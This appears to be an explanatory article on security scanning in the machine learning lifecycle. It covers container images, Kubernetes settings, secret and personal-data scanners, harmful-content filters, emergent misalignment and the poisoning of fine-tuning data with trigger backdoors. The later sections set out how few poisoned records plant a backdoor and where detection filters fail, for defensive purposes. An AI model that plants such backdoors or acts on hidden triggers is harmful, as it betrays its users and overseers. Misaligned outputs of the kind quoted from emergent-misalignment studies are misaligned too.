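# Security scanning in the machine learning lifecycle: fine-tuning data, container images and Kubernetes deployments

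## How a fine-tuned model is built and deployed, and what can go wrong

Security scanning is the automatic inspection of software, data and settings for signs of security problems. Software teams have long scanned their own code and the packages it depends on. Teams that adapt machine learning models have more to scan, because a bad training example or a tampered file of model weights can do as much harm as a flawed library. Building and running such models in repeatable, largely automated steps is usually called machine learning operations, or MLOps. It borrows its methods from DevOps, which combines software development and day-to-day operation in one process.

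A hypothetical kitchen appliance retailer wants an assistant that answers customers' questions. It downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for others to run, and fine-tunes the model on its 50,000 records of past support conversations. The retailer then packs the fine-tuned model into a container image and serves it from a Kubernetes cluster.

### From support records to a running service

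A language model is a very large mathematical function, and its weights are the numbers in that function. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Each of the retailer's records pairs a customer's message with a support agent's reply. The training program feeds the message to the model, measures the probability the model gave to the agent's actual words, and adjusts the weights slightly to make those words more probable. After a few passes over the 50,000 records, the model writes much like the retailer's support desk. The procedure does not distinguish good records from bad ones, so if a reply contains a password or a false refund rule, the weights shift towards reproducing that too.

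Training produces a model file. The retailer's model has eight billion weights of two bytes each, so the weights take up 16 gigabytes. Running the model requires a program to load the file, a Python interpreter, a machine learning library and the software that drives the GPUs (the processors that do the arithmetic). The engineers put all of this into a container image, a packaged file system holding a program and the software it needs. A container is a running instance of an image.

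An image is a stack of layers, each of which adds or changes files on top of the layer below. Docker's *Understanding the image layers* explains that a team can reuse the base layers of somebody else's image and add only what its own application needs. The retailer therefore also inherits any flaws in the base. When a container starts, it gets a writable layer on top, which is deleted with the container and leaves the image unchanged, according to other Docker documentation.

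A file deleted from a container image can still be recovered from an earlier layer. When a program changes a file from a lower layer, the change goes into a copy in the upper layer. According to an older edition of Docker's documentation, the original stays intact in the lower layer, hidden from applications. The same holds when engineers build an image. If an engineer copies an access token into the image in one build step and deletes it in the next, anyone who obtains the image can still extract the token.

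The finished image goes to a registry, a server that stores images and delivers them on request. A user can request an image by tag or by digest. A tag such as `1.4` is a label that the retailer, or an intruder in its registry, can move to a different image. A digest is a cryptographic hash of the image's content, so different content has a different digest. The Kubernetes documentation page *Images* recommends using a digest wherever every copy must run the same code, and advises against the tag `latest` in production because it makes the running version hard to trace. A scan report that identifies its subject only as "support-assistant 1.4" may describe an image that no longer carries that tag. Including the digest identifies the exact image scanned. Using digests requires some extra tooling because, as Google Cloud's *Using container image digests in Kubernetes manifests* explains, a team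 learns the digest only after publishing the image, and each new build changes it.

Kubernetes is an open-source system that runs containers on a group of machines, the cluster. Its smallest unit is the pod, one or more containers that share storage and a network address. Engineers describe what they want in a manifest, a file that states how Kubernetes should run a workload. The retailer's first attempt looks like this:

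```yaml
apiVersion: apps/v1
kind: Deployment
metadata:
  name: support-assistant
spec:
  replicas: 2
  selector:
    matchLabels:
      app: support-assistant
  template:
    metadata:
      labels:
        app: support-assistant
    spec:
      containers:
      - name: server
        image: registry.example/support-assistant:1.4
        resources:
          limits:
            nvidia.com/gpu: 1
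```

The manifest requests two identical pods with one GPU each. It works but has several weaknesses. It identifies the image by tag. It allows the container to run as root, the user with unlimited rights inside the container, although Kubernetes' *Pods* recommends a non-root user. It also doesn't specify a service account, the identity under which a program in the cluster calls the Kubernetes interface. Kubernetes then assigns the default account of the namespace (a named partition of the cluster) and automatically places that account's credentials in the pod, as Kubernetes' *Service Accounts* explains. Where role-based access control (RBAC), the rules on who may do what, is switched on, the default account starts with almost no permissions. If an engineer grants it more, every pod in the namespace without its own account receives them too.

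Training can run on the cluster as well. *Enabling Adversarial Robustness in AI Models through Kubeflow MLOps* (Bouras, Korontanis and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup in which Kubeflow, an open-source tool for machine learning on Kubernetes, starts a temporary pod with GPU access. That pod trains the model and saves it to a persistent volume, which is storage that outlives the pod, and a separate serving pod loads the model from there. The model in the paper was a small classifier of handwritten digits, but a language model can be trained and served the same way. An image scan does not cover weights stored on a volume. The retailer packs its weights into the image, so its image scan can at least reach the file.

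### How this differs from ordinary software delivery

In ordinary software delivery, a colleague can read each code change before it ships. A fine-tuned model also depends on data and on weights that came from elsewhere. Nobody can review eight billion weights one by one, and a change can be harmful without altering any code or data record. *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), describes an insider who edits a configuration file to raise a less trustworthy source's share of the training data from 50% to 70%. Each record is acceptable on its own, so the usual validation may not catch the change.

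Retraining creates more to scan because each round can bring in new data and produce new weights. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists continuous training among the practices that MLOps adds to DevOps, and OpenSSF notes that the pace leaves little room for manual security reviews. If the retailer retrains every month, last month's scan does not cover the new records.

The retailer's image is also large, with 16 gigabytes of model weights plus the GPU libraries. A scanner has to unpack and read all of it, and an engineer who sets a file-size limit to save time may exclude the model file from the scan without noticing.

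Machine learning jobs also tend to have more access than a web server. They need expensive GPUs, which attackers may want to use for themselves, and access to large stores of data. The survey *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025) identifies notebooks (interactive documents in which data scientists write and run code) and experiment trackers as tools whose permissions are often broad enough to let an attacker steal data or insert a backdoor. It also describes an exercise on Microsoft's Azure machine learning service in which a red team (testers playing the attacker) used compromised credentials to go from ordinary user rights to administrator rights, then corrupted model outputs and extracted sensitive training data.

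### Five kinds of problem

A known vulnerability is a publicly reported flaw, usually listed under a CVE identifier. It is normally an honest mistake, such as a bug in the image library that the retailer's server uses to read customers' photographs.

Malicious code, by contrast, is planted deliberately. It can arrive in a package or in a model file, since some model formats and repositories include code that runs when the model is loaded. *Towards Secure MLOps* describes an incident in which attackers impersonated a genuine dependency of the PyTorch library with a package they uploaded to PyPI, the public index of Python software. Many users' machines installed the package during routine updates, and it sent the attackers' servers system information and SSH keys, which are used to log in remotely.

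Secrets are credentials such as passwords, private keys and access tokens. The retailer can leak them in at least three places. A customer may have typed a password into a support message, an engineer may have left a registry token in an image layer, and a manifest may contain a database password in plain text. Anyone who finds a secret can do whatever that credential permits. According to the same survey, IBM's X-Force researchers showed that attackers with valid credentials for widely used MLOps platforms could poison training data and steal models.

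Unsafe configuration means settings that allow more than the job requires. Such settings can let an outsider in even when the software has no bugs and the images are clean. Bouras and colleagues summarise two earlier studies of Kubernetes and list common causes of security problems, including poor cluster configuration, unchanged default settings, weak network policies, badly configured RBAC and insecure storage of secrets. Their own attack scenario begins with an insider who is allowed to deploy pods and uses one to copy the trained model from the shared volume.

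Poisoned data consists of records that somebody planted to make the trained model behave as they want. The result may be a general bias or a backdoor, which is learned behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger. Anyone could plant such records at the retailer by writing to customer support, because support conversations become next month's training data.

| Problem | Kind of scan | Step in the retailer's project |
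|---|---|---|
| Known vulnerability | Vulnerability scanner, which looks up installed packages in an advisory database | After each image build, and repeatedly while the image is in use |
| Malicious code | Model-file scanner; package scanner | Before anyone loads the downloaded model or installs a package; again on the finished image |
| Leaked secret | Secret scanner | On the records before training; on code and manifests before they enter the shared repository; on every image layer |
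| Unsafe configuration | Configuration scanner; checks on the live cluster | On manifests before deployment; at admission control, where the cluster accepts or refuses a workload; on the running cluster |
| Poisoned data | Filters and anomaly detection on records; behavioural tests of the model | Before training; after each training run |

OpenSSF maps ten machine learning risks listed by the security foundation OWASP onto nine stages of MLOps. Supply chain attacks, which exploit bought-in or downloaded components, apply to every stage except monitoring. Poisoned data appears at five stages, including testing, where tampered test data can let a bad model pass. *Towards Secure MLOps* divides the attack surface into three parts: design and setup, model development and evaluation, and operations. It stresses that attacks cross from one part to another. For instance, weak access control at setup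 can later let an attacker swap a dataset.

The table does not cover some well-known attacks, such as adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker subtly modifies to make a deployed model err. Zhang and colleagues distinguish these from data poisoning, which happens during training. Scans before deployment cannot find adversarial examples because the attacker submits them only once the model is in use. Defending against them requires testing and monitoring the model in use.

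### Matching and judging

A scan can work by matching, which means comparing what it finds with a list of known problems, such as vulnerable package versions, hashes of known malware or forbidden settings. Matching gives clear, repeatable results, and an engineer can check each one against the list entry that caused it. However, it misses vulnerabilities that nobody has reported and vulnerable libraries that the scanner fails to identify. A clean result can also become outdated. The retailer's image can pass on Monday and fail unchanged on Friday because someone added an entry to the list on Wednesday.

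Lists also reflect the problems their compilers had in mind. OpenSSF finds that established tools such as OWASP's Dependency-Check help with software libraries but fall short on model weights and the origin of training data. Static code scanners, which examine code without running it, have a similar gap. They may report a call to `eval()`, a Python function that executes text as code, but miss that an evaluation script tests the model too little for the results to be meaningful.

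The alternative is to judge whether something looks wrong, for example with a statistical measure of how unusual a record is or a classifier trained on examples of malicious code. This can catch problems nobody has catalogued, so it is essential for poisoned data, which can never be listed completely. But an anomaly detector can flag harmless records and miss harmful ones. If a kettle overheats and two thousand customers write nearly the same complaint in a week, the detector may well flag them all. It may miss fifty poisoned records written in the support desk's ordinary tone. OpenSSF notes that an anomaly can be a real event or the work of an attacker, and recommends that subject-matter experts examine suspicious data.

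Many scanners combine the two. For example, a secret scanner can match the fixed format of a cloud provider's keys and also flag any long string that looks random.

### Measuring a scan

Suppose that 100 of the retailer's 50,000 records contain a secret. A scanner flags 400 records, and 80 of those really do contain one.

- Precision is the share of alarms that are right: 80 out of 400, or 20%.
- Recall is the share of real problems that raise an alarm: 80 out of 100, or 80%.
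- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that raise an alarm: 320 out of 49,900, or about 0.64%.

Four in five alarms are wrong despite a false positive rate below 1%, because harmless records outnumber bad ones by 499 to 1. At that ratio, even a tiny error rate on harmless records produces more alarms than the real problems do. Precision is lower still when problems are rarer: with the same recall and false positive rate but only ten bad records in the set, the scanner would flag eight of them along with roughly 320 harmless ones, for a precision of about 2.4%. A low false positive rate in a product description is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common the problem was in the test data. The definition matters too, because some people use the term to mean the share of alarms that are wrong, which is 80% in the retailer's case.

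Low precision wastes hours and can also weaken security. OpenSSF describes an attacker who sends a monitoring system strange but harmless inputs until the operators stop reading its alerts. A scanner can have the same effect on its users without an attacker if four in five of its alerts are false.

Recall is harder to measure than precision. The retailer can calculate precision by checking the 400 flagged records by hand, but the 20 secrets the scanner missed are somewhere among 49,600 records that nobody has looked at. To estimate recall, the team has to either read a random sample of the unflagged records or plant fake secrets and count how many the scanner finds. The sample needs to be large when problems are rare, and planting measures recall only for secrets that resemble the planted ones.

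## Checking fine-tuning data for secrets, personal data and harmful content

The retailer exports its 50,000 records from its help-desk software. The engineers also want to mix in a public instruction dataset from Hugging Face, a widely used host of open models and datasets, so that the assistant stays fluent outside support topics. The checks in this section process one record at a time. Their order matters because scanners miss more in text full of leftover markup.

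### Opening a downloaded dataset

A dataset repository can contain a Python script as well as text. Hugging Face's `datasets` library used to download and run such scripts to fetch and arrange the records, so an engineer who loaded a dataset could run a stranger's code with their own permissions. In 2024 the library began to require users to consent explicitly by setting `trust_remote_code`. Version 4.0, released in July 2025, removed support for these scripts and reads only data formats such as JSON Lines, CSV and Parquet.

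Older versions still run the scripts, and a training environment may stay on an old version because another package needs it. The retailer should check which version it has installed, search its training code for `trust_remote_code`, and review the repository's file list before loading anything. Datasets saved in Python's pickle format need the same care as model files because they can also run code when loaded.

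### Format, schema and duplicates

Fine-tuning data is often stored as JSON Lines, a text format with one record per line. A schema check is a short program that parses each line and confirms that the customer's message and the agent's reply both exist and contain text. It should also flag records longer than the training program accepts, because some programs cut these off and the model then learns from replies that have no ending. Chat models mark each speaker's turn with reserved strings, so the check should also search for those. If a customer pasted such a string into a message, the training program may treat the rest of the message as a new turn.

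ModelBrew's *The unglamorous bug in every fine-tuning tutorial* lists common faults and describes a way to test for them. The company, which offers a free data-cleaning tool, planted exact duplicates, empty replies and one-word replies in four public datasets, each at about 1% of rows, plus smaller amounts of leftover HTML and stray white space. It reports that its tool caught the planted faults but gives no count of false alarms. One of the datasets, a collection of finance questions, already contained personal data.

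Cleaning up the text at this stage helps the later scans. For example, an invisible zero-width character in the middle of an access token can stop a secret scanner's pattern from matching.

Exact duplicates are easy to find by hashing each record and comparing the hashes. A common way to find near-duplicates is to split each text into overlapping runs of a few words, then divide the number of runs two texts share by the number of distinct runs across both. Two complaints that share 40 of 50 distinct runs score 0.8. The team sets a threshold and keeps only one copy when texts score above it. Because the retailer's records form about 1.25 billion pairs, tools estimate the score from short fingerprints (a technique called MinHash) and compare only the likely matches.

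Duplicates also increase privacy risk. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that language models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about a thousand times more often, on average, than one that appeared once. Removing duplicate records does not fully solve this for the retailer, because an agent's name and direct phone number may appear at the end of 3,000 otherwise different replies. The team should also count lines that recur across records.

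### Why a secret or a name in the data matters

A model can memorise parts of its training data and repeat them when given the right prompt. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered more than 600 passages of training text from GPT-2, including names, phone numbers and email addresses (*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, 2021). Some of these passages had appeared in only one training document. If the retailer trains its assistant on a customer's password, the assistant could reveal it to any user, and deleting the record afterwards does not remove the password from the weights.

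However, a correct answer does not always prove memorisation. A model that completes an email address may have built it from a name and employer in the prompt. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) is designed to distinguish memorisation from this kind of inference. It uses both prompts that name a person and generic requests for email addresses or phone numbers, which give no clue to any particular address or number.

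Credentials are common in text collected from the web. Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, scanned 400 terabytes of data from the December 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. He found 11,908 working secrets, each confirmed by a successful login to its service, spread over 2.76 million pages. One key appeared 57,029 times. He did not count the far larger number of strings that merely looked like secrets. Leon works for Truffle Security, which makes TruffleHog, the scanner he used. Despite the title, he did not scan DeepSeek's own training set or test whether any model repeats the keys.

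### Finding secrets

Many access tokens have a fixed prefix, length and set of characters, so a scanner can find them with a regular expression, a formal pattern for text. For secrets without a fixed format, scanners often measure entropy, which is higher when a string's characters are more varied and evenly distributed. A string of 32 different characters scores 5 bits per character, while `kettle2024` scores about 2.7. An entropy threshold therefore tends to catch random keys, but also to flag harmless tracking codes and file hashes and to miss passwords that people make up.

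Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, generated credentials from scanners' own rules and varied the text around them. Gitleaks 8.21.2, a popular open-source scanner, missed six of the nine credential types it otherwise detected when a comma, closing bracket or ampersand followed the credential. The rules for those six types accept only a short list of characters after the credential, and Mishra's account of the list does not include the backslash. JSON Lines stores a line break within a message as a backslash and the letter n, so the scanner may miss a credential that comes just before a line break. The retailer should therefore extract the message text and scan that instead of the raw file.

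TruffleHog had no such problem with surrounding characters, but it found only six of ten credential types when each appeared alone. It detected an Amazon Web Services access key only when the matching secret key was also present. If a customer pastes only one of the two keys into a support message, TruffleHog may miss it. Mishra also tested her own scanner, but she declines to rank the three because ten credential types are too few to support a ranking.

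A trained classifier can improve precision by reading the text around each candidate. *IssueGuard* (Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) uses 761 regular expressions to find candidates in GitHub issue reports, then uses CodeBERT, a small language model trained on code and text, to decide which ones are real. Issue reports mix ordinary prose with pasted logs, so they are the closest match to support messages among these tests. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (Rahman, Wahab and colleagues, 2025) applies the same two steps to source code with larger models. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a small open model, instead reads the whole text and labels personal data and secrets directly. Its developers report their own tests in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026). The table also includes *Secrets That Survive Everything*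 (2026), which tested scanners on 194 credentials exposed by live web applications.

| Tool | Text scanned | Precision | Recall | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruffleHog | Issue reports | 55.4% | 93.9% | Rahman and colleagues, 2026 |
| Gitleaks | Issue reports | 49.1% | 90.2% | Rahman and colleagues, 2026 |
| CodeBERT classifier | Issue reports | 92.5% | 92.9% | Rahman and colleagues, 2026 |
| CodeBERT classifier | 178 popular GitHub projects | 51.0% | 86.7% | Rahman and colleagues, 2026 |
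| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | Source code, half the candidates real | 98.6% | 98.5% | Rahman and colleagues, 2025 |
| Privacy Filter | Source code, scored by word fragment | 74.7% | 96.5% | de Bourcy and colleagues |
| TruffleHog | Live web applications | 89.9% | 36.6% | *Secrets That Survive Everything* |

TruffleHog's recall was 93.9% on issue reports and 36.6% on web applications. Part of the gap may come from how the researchers built the test sets. The issue-report set contains only candidates that the 761 expressions had already found, so a secret in an unusual format never counts as a miss. The source-code set has the same limitation.

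Precision also depends on the proportion of real secrets among the candidates. With a few examples in its prompt, GPT-4o reached 93% precision and 95% recall on the source-code set, where half the candidates were real. With the same error rates and only one real secret in ten candidates, its precision would be about 61%. The CodeBERT classifier's fall from 92.5% to 51.0% on the 178 projects suggests how much a benchmark can overstate a tool's performance.

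None of these results is good evidence of how well a tool would find the secrets that the retailer's customers are likely to write. The source-code test draws on a collection of 15,084 real secrets, only 150 of which are passwords. The password in "My password is kettle2024" has no distinctive format, so a tool has to rely on the words nearby to find it. In a synthetic test by de Bourcy and colleagues, Privacy Filter found 71% of secrets when a phrase naming the secret came before it, 42% when the phrase came after it and 36% when there was no such phrase. The retailer could add a simple rule that sends any record containing "password", "PIN" or "login" to a person or a local model. The rule would raise many false alarms, but the team can check how many passwords it catches by planting some in the data, written the way customers write them.

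When a scan finds a real secret, the team should replace it with a placeholder in the record and have its owner revoke it, because support staff and everyone with access to the export may already have seen it. Checking whether a customer's key still works means logging in to somebody else's system, so it is better to use TruffleHog's automatic verification only on the retailer's own credentials.

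### Finding personal data

Scanners use pattern matching to find personal data with a fixed format, such as email addresses and card numbers. For data without one, such as names and home addresses, they commonly use a named-entity model, a small neural network that labels words as people, organisations or locations. Presidio, an open-source tool originally from Microsoft, combines the two methods.

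Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested Presidio on 100 tidy synthetic sentences and 560 messy ones with typing errors, abbreviations and missing punctuation. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) tested it on chats between tutors and pupils, and *PIIBench* (2026) tested it on a benchmark that combines several public datasets.

| Text scanned by Presidio | Precision | Recall | Study |
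|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy synthetic sentences | 75.5% | 89.3% | Zafar and Nowaczyk |
| Messy synthetic sentences | 74.4% | 78.0% | Zafar and Nowaczyk |
| Maths tutoring chats | 25.4% | 74.7% | *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* |
| Merged benchmark | 15.2% | 12.7% | *PIIBench* |

The scoring rules explain some of this spread. Zafar and Nowaczyk counted a detection as correct if it overlapped the right passage at all, while *PIIBench* required the exact start, end and type. A scanner that marks a street but misses the house number is scored as correct under the overlap rule, even though the house number stays in the training data.

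Presidio's accuracy also depends on the kind of text. In the tutoring chats, it mistook ordinary numbers for identifiers, and it could do the same with the many order numbers and appliance model numbers in the retailer's records. Messy writing mainly hurt recall for places, which fell from 72.5% to 45.7%, while recall for US social security numbers and IP addresses stayed at 100%.

Overall recall also doesn't show how much of the most sensitive data a tool misses. In *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual benchmark that grades personal data by sensitivity, Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive items, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Small language models are less dependable. Qwen2.5-3B, which Zafar and Nowaczyk tested, labelled many card numbers as social security numbers and returned unparseable output for 14 of the 560 messy sentences. Larger models usually run on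 a provider's servers, so using them would disclose the data the retailer is trying to protect, which its contract and privacy rules may not allow.

A detector's score can depend heavily on how personal data is defined. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, compared four detectors, including one they had built at Cisco. They set each detector to raise a false alarm on at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations for each kind of data, then measured recall on two public benchmarks. On one benchmark, they used new labels that counted a string as an identity number only if something in the sentence indicated what it was. Under these labels, the Cisco detector found 92% of social security numbers and a detector from NVIDIA found 49%. The benchmark's original labels also counted many bare strings without such evidence, and the same output scored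 24% and 13% against them. Cisco had trained its detector on labels of the new kind.

With the 0.1% limit, the retailer could plan for up to about 50 false alarms for each kind of data in 50,000 records, which a person can review in a day or so. The retailer would have to set the thresholds again on its own records, because its order numbers don't resemble the test conversations.

Fine-tuning a detector on a few labelled records can also improve it considerably. On synthetic legal and medical questions, Privacy Filter started at 41% precision and 80% recall, according to de Bourcy and colleagues. After fine-tuning on a tenth of the dataset's training examples, it reached 96% on both. In this dataset, only information about the person asking counts as personal data, so much of the gain came from learning that rule. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026), which presents a competing detector, also reports low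 precision for Privacy Filter on legal and medical text, at 25% to 27% before any fine-tuning.

The retailer therefore needs to write its own rule first. It might decide to remove customers' names, addresses and phone numbers but keep its public helpline number, which the assistant should be able to give out. Two people can then label a few hundred records by that rule, and the team can measure each scanner against their labels. Replacing a customer's name with an invented one keeps the sentence natural, whereas a placeholder such as `[NAME]` may turn up in the assistant's replies.

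### Filtering harmful and off-topic text

Harmful text has no fixed format, and having a language model judge every document is expensive at large scale. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) addresses this with a two-stage filter, designed to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained from scratch.

The first stage is a blocklist of specialist terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. Any document with fewer than two of these terms goes straight into the training data. About 91.6% of the documents in the main training set passed this way, so they needed only a simple text search. The filter sends the rest to ModernBERT, a small language model that the researchers fine-tuned as a classifier on 198,184 labelled documents. ModernBERT processes the whole document, estimates the probability that the content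 is unwanted, and rejects the document if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

The classifier keeps harmless documents that the blocklist would remove for using specialist words. In the final part of training, which used a smaller set of selected text, the blocklist alone would have removed 9.36% of documents. Adding the classifier cut that to 4.96%. These figures don't measure the filter's precision. The classifier stage used an estimated 0.83% of the computation used to train the model. The filtered models showed no loss of unrelated abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them the missing knowledge. They could still use such knowledge when the prompt contained it.

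The filter was built for pretraining data, the general text from which a model first learns language. A developer with hundreds of millions of documents can tolerate losing some harmless ones. The retailer has only 50,000 records, and losing 8% of them might remove most of its examples on a rare product. The retailer can also run a classifier on every record with little extra computation. By a rough count of arithmetic operations, running a model the size of ModernBERT once over all the records would take about 2% of the computation of one training pass over the retailer's eight-billion-weight model.

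The retailer can still use a blocklist to catch insults, threats and sexual language. Customers' messages will contain some of this, but a record in which an agent answers an angry customer politely is worth keeping, so the filter should score the reply separately from the message. For off-topic records, the team can train a small classifier on records that staff have sorted by hand, or use a language model to check whether the conversation is about one of the retailer's products or services.

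### Flawed work can be harmful too

A record can pass every check described so far and still damage the model's behavior. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws and did not mention them. On eight selected open-ended questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

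A model fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did one trained on the same flawed code in examples where the user had asked for it for a security class. The flaws alone were evidently not enough to cause misalignment. It also mattered that the assistant gave flawed code to someone who had not asked for it.

Later studies found the same effect outside programming. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and the effect appeared in a model with only half a billion weights. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained models on mixtures of correct and incorrect advice. The share of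 incorrect data needed to cause misalignment ranged from 25% to 75%, depending on the subject. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the misalignment.

A harm filter that checks only for offensive language would pass nearly all of this data. The equivalent in the retailer's records is a polite reply that tells a customer to bypass a kettle's safety switch, or denies them a refund they are owed. A few such replies among 50,000 would be a far smaller share than in OpenAI's experiment, but each can still teach the assistant a wrong answer. The risk is greater if the retailer buys a batch of synthetic conversations, or if one badly trained team wrote most of the replies on a topic.

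Checking for flawed work requires something to compare it with. A language model acting as judge can read the customer's message and the reply together with the relevant product manual and the refund policy in force on that date, then mark any reply that contradicts them. The judge needs the customer's message because, as the security-class comparison showed, the same answer can be acceptable or harmful depending on the request. If the retailer also trains on code, it can run a static code scanner and the code's own tests. Product specialists should review the flagged replies and a random sample of the others. The team can also plant replies with known errors to estimate how many the judge misses.

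## Looking for deliberately poisoned fine-tuning data

An attacker can plant or alter records to steer the trained model. These records can be fluent, polite and accurate, so they may pass every check in the previous section. Poisoning is deliberate, whereas emergent misalignment can arise by accident from careless records.

Some poison changes a model's behaviour in general. For example, a kettle manufacturer might want the retailer's assistant to praise its brand in every conversation. Other poison plants a backdoor, which has no visible effect until an input contains the trigger. The assistant might apply the refund policy correctly unless a customer uses one odd phrase, and then always approve the refund. The retailer's usual test questions won't contain that phrase, so the assistant will pass them.

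### How few poisoned records are enough

Earlier studies usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model that would be an enormous amount of text, which made the threat look remote. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this assumption. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. For the 13-billion-weight model, 250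 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The same researchers also poisoned fine-tuning data, which is closer to the retailer's situation. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model of the same size as the retailer's, on data meant to make it refuse harmful requests unless a trigger appeared. As they varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 records, the backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned records and very little on the amount of clean data. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface gave the same result. Llama behaved normally when the trigger was absent or when the prompt contained a similar phrase, so a tester would be unlikely to find the backdoor by chance.

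The retailer therefore can't dilute a backdoor by mixing in more clean records. It also can't treat 250 as a safety limit, because that number comes from pretraining experiments on one simple behaviour. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier attack on instruction data that needed only 100 records. In one of their pretraining experiments, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive the full training of a commercial model.

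The effect of poison without a trigger may depend on its share of the data rather than the number of poisoned records. In *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tried to give models a favourable attitude to a person, country or religion. They found that 2,000 poisoned records among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. A commenter on their post plausibly suggested that clean records do nothing to counteract a backdoor because they almost never contain its trigger, whereas every clean record pulls a general attitude back towards normal.

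Larger models do not seem to resist poisoning better. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) had already fine-tuned 24 open-weight models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 records that included up to 100 poisoned ones. Larger models picked up more of the bad behaviour from harmful answers and from politically slanted news. The trend was similar for a backdoor in generated code but was not statistically significant. One model family, Gemma 2, showed the opposite trend, possibly because its smallest member was unusually vulnerable. Bowen's team kept the dataset the same size, while Souly's pretraining experiments increased it with model size, as developers do in practice. The two results are compatible, since a larger model's faster learning from each example could offset the extra clean data.

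OpenAI's moderation system disabled the versions of GPT-4o that Bowen and colleagues had trained on harmful answers. It allowed a version trained on the slanted news, although that version had learned the bias almost completely.

### Perplexity and training loss

The simplest filters look for text that a language model finds improbable. The model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it. For a text of L tokens:

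loss = −(1/L) × the sum of log p(token | earlier tokens)

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gave every token in a text a probability of one quarter, the text's perplexity would be 4. A perplexity filter scores each record with a model that has not seen the data and sends the highest-scoring records to a reviewer. A training-loss filter uses the fine-tuned model to find replies that the model still fits badly after training.

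Checking perplexity should expose gibberish, including poison like Souly's, which contained strings of random tokens. It will also flag customer messages that are badly typed or contain a pasted row of part numbers. A variant deletes one word at a time and checks whether perplexity drops sharply, which can reveal a trigger word that doesn't belong in its sentence. Both checks are weak against poison written in ordinary prose.

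The training-loss filter did badly in the one direct test covered here. Li (2026), in *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function*, ranked training examples by loss and found no poisoned ones in the top 1,000. A random 1,000 examples from a dataset with 2% poison, like Li's main one, would include about 20. The filter probably failed because a trigger always followed by the same answer is easy to learn, so the model soon fits the poisoned examples better than many clean ones. Removing many high-loss examples also reduced the model's accuracy, since clean but difficult examples have high loss too.

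### Outliers in words and representations

Inside a language model, each text becomes a series of long lists of numbers, or vectors, called internal representations. Poisoned records might form a group there even when their wording looks normal. The spectral signature method, from 2018, takes one vector h per record, subtracts the average vector μ, and finds the direction v along which the results vary most. Each record's score is its squared distance along that direction:

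score = (v · (h − μ))²

The team removes the records with the highest scores. Activation clustering, also from 2018, instead splits the vectors into two groups and treats the unusual group as suspect. Both methods were designed for classifiers and process the data one label at a time, but support replies have no labels. Li also objects that such methods depend on knowing something about the attack in advance.

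Other filters take their vectors from a separate embedding model, which turns texts of similar meaning into similar vectors. Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues tested one such filter in *Insider Training*, a study from the London research programme LASR Labs that has not been peer-reviewed. The filter measures how similar each record is to its nearest neighbours in the suspect dataset and in a reference dataset known to be clean. It flags records that are consistently closer to the suspect data. A second filter compares how often each word occurs in the two datasets and flags records containing words whose frequency differs abnormally. The researchers set the thresholds on another clean dataset, aiming for false alarms on 1% of clean records with the neighbour filter and 5% with the word filter.

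The neighbour filter caught 16% of the poisoned records in one fine-tuning dataset and 7% in another. The word filter caught 2% and 6%, about what it would have flagged in clean data. Both filters did better on some of the data for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and a grader scores them. The neighbour filter caught 68% of the poisoned prompts in one of these sets and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones, but it caught 6% and 11% of the poisoned prompts in the other two.

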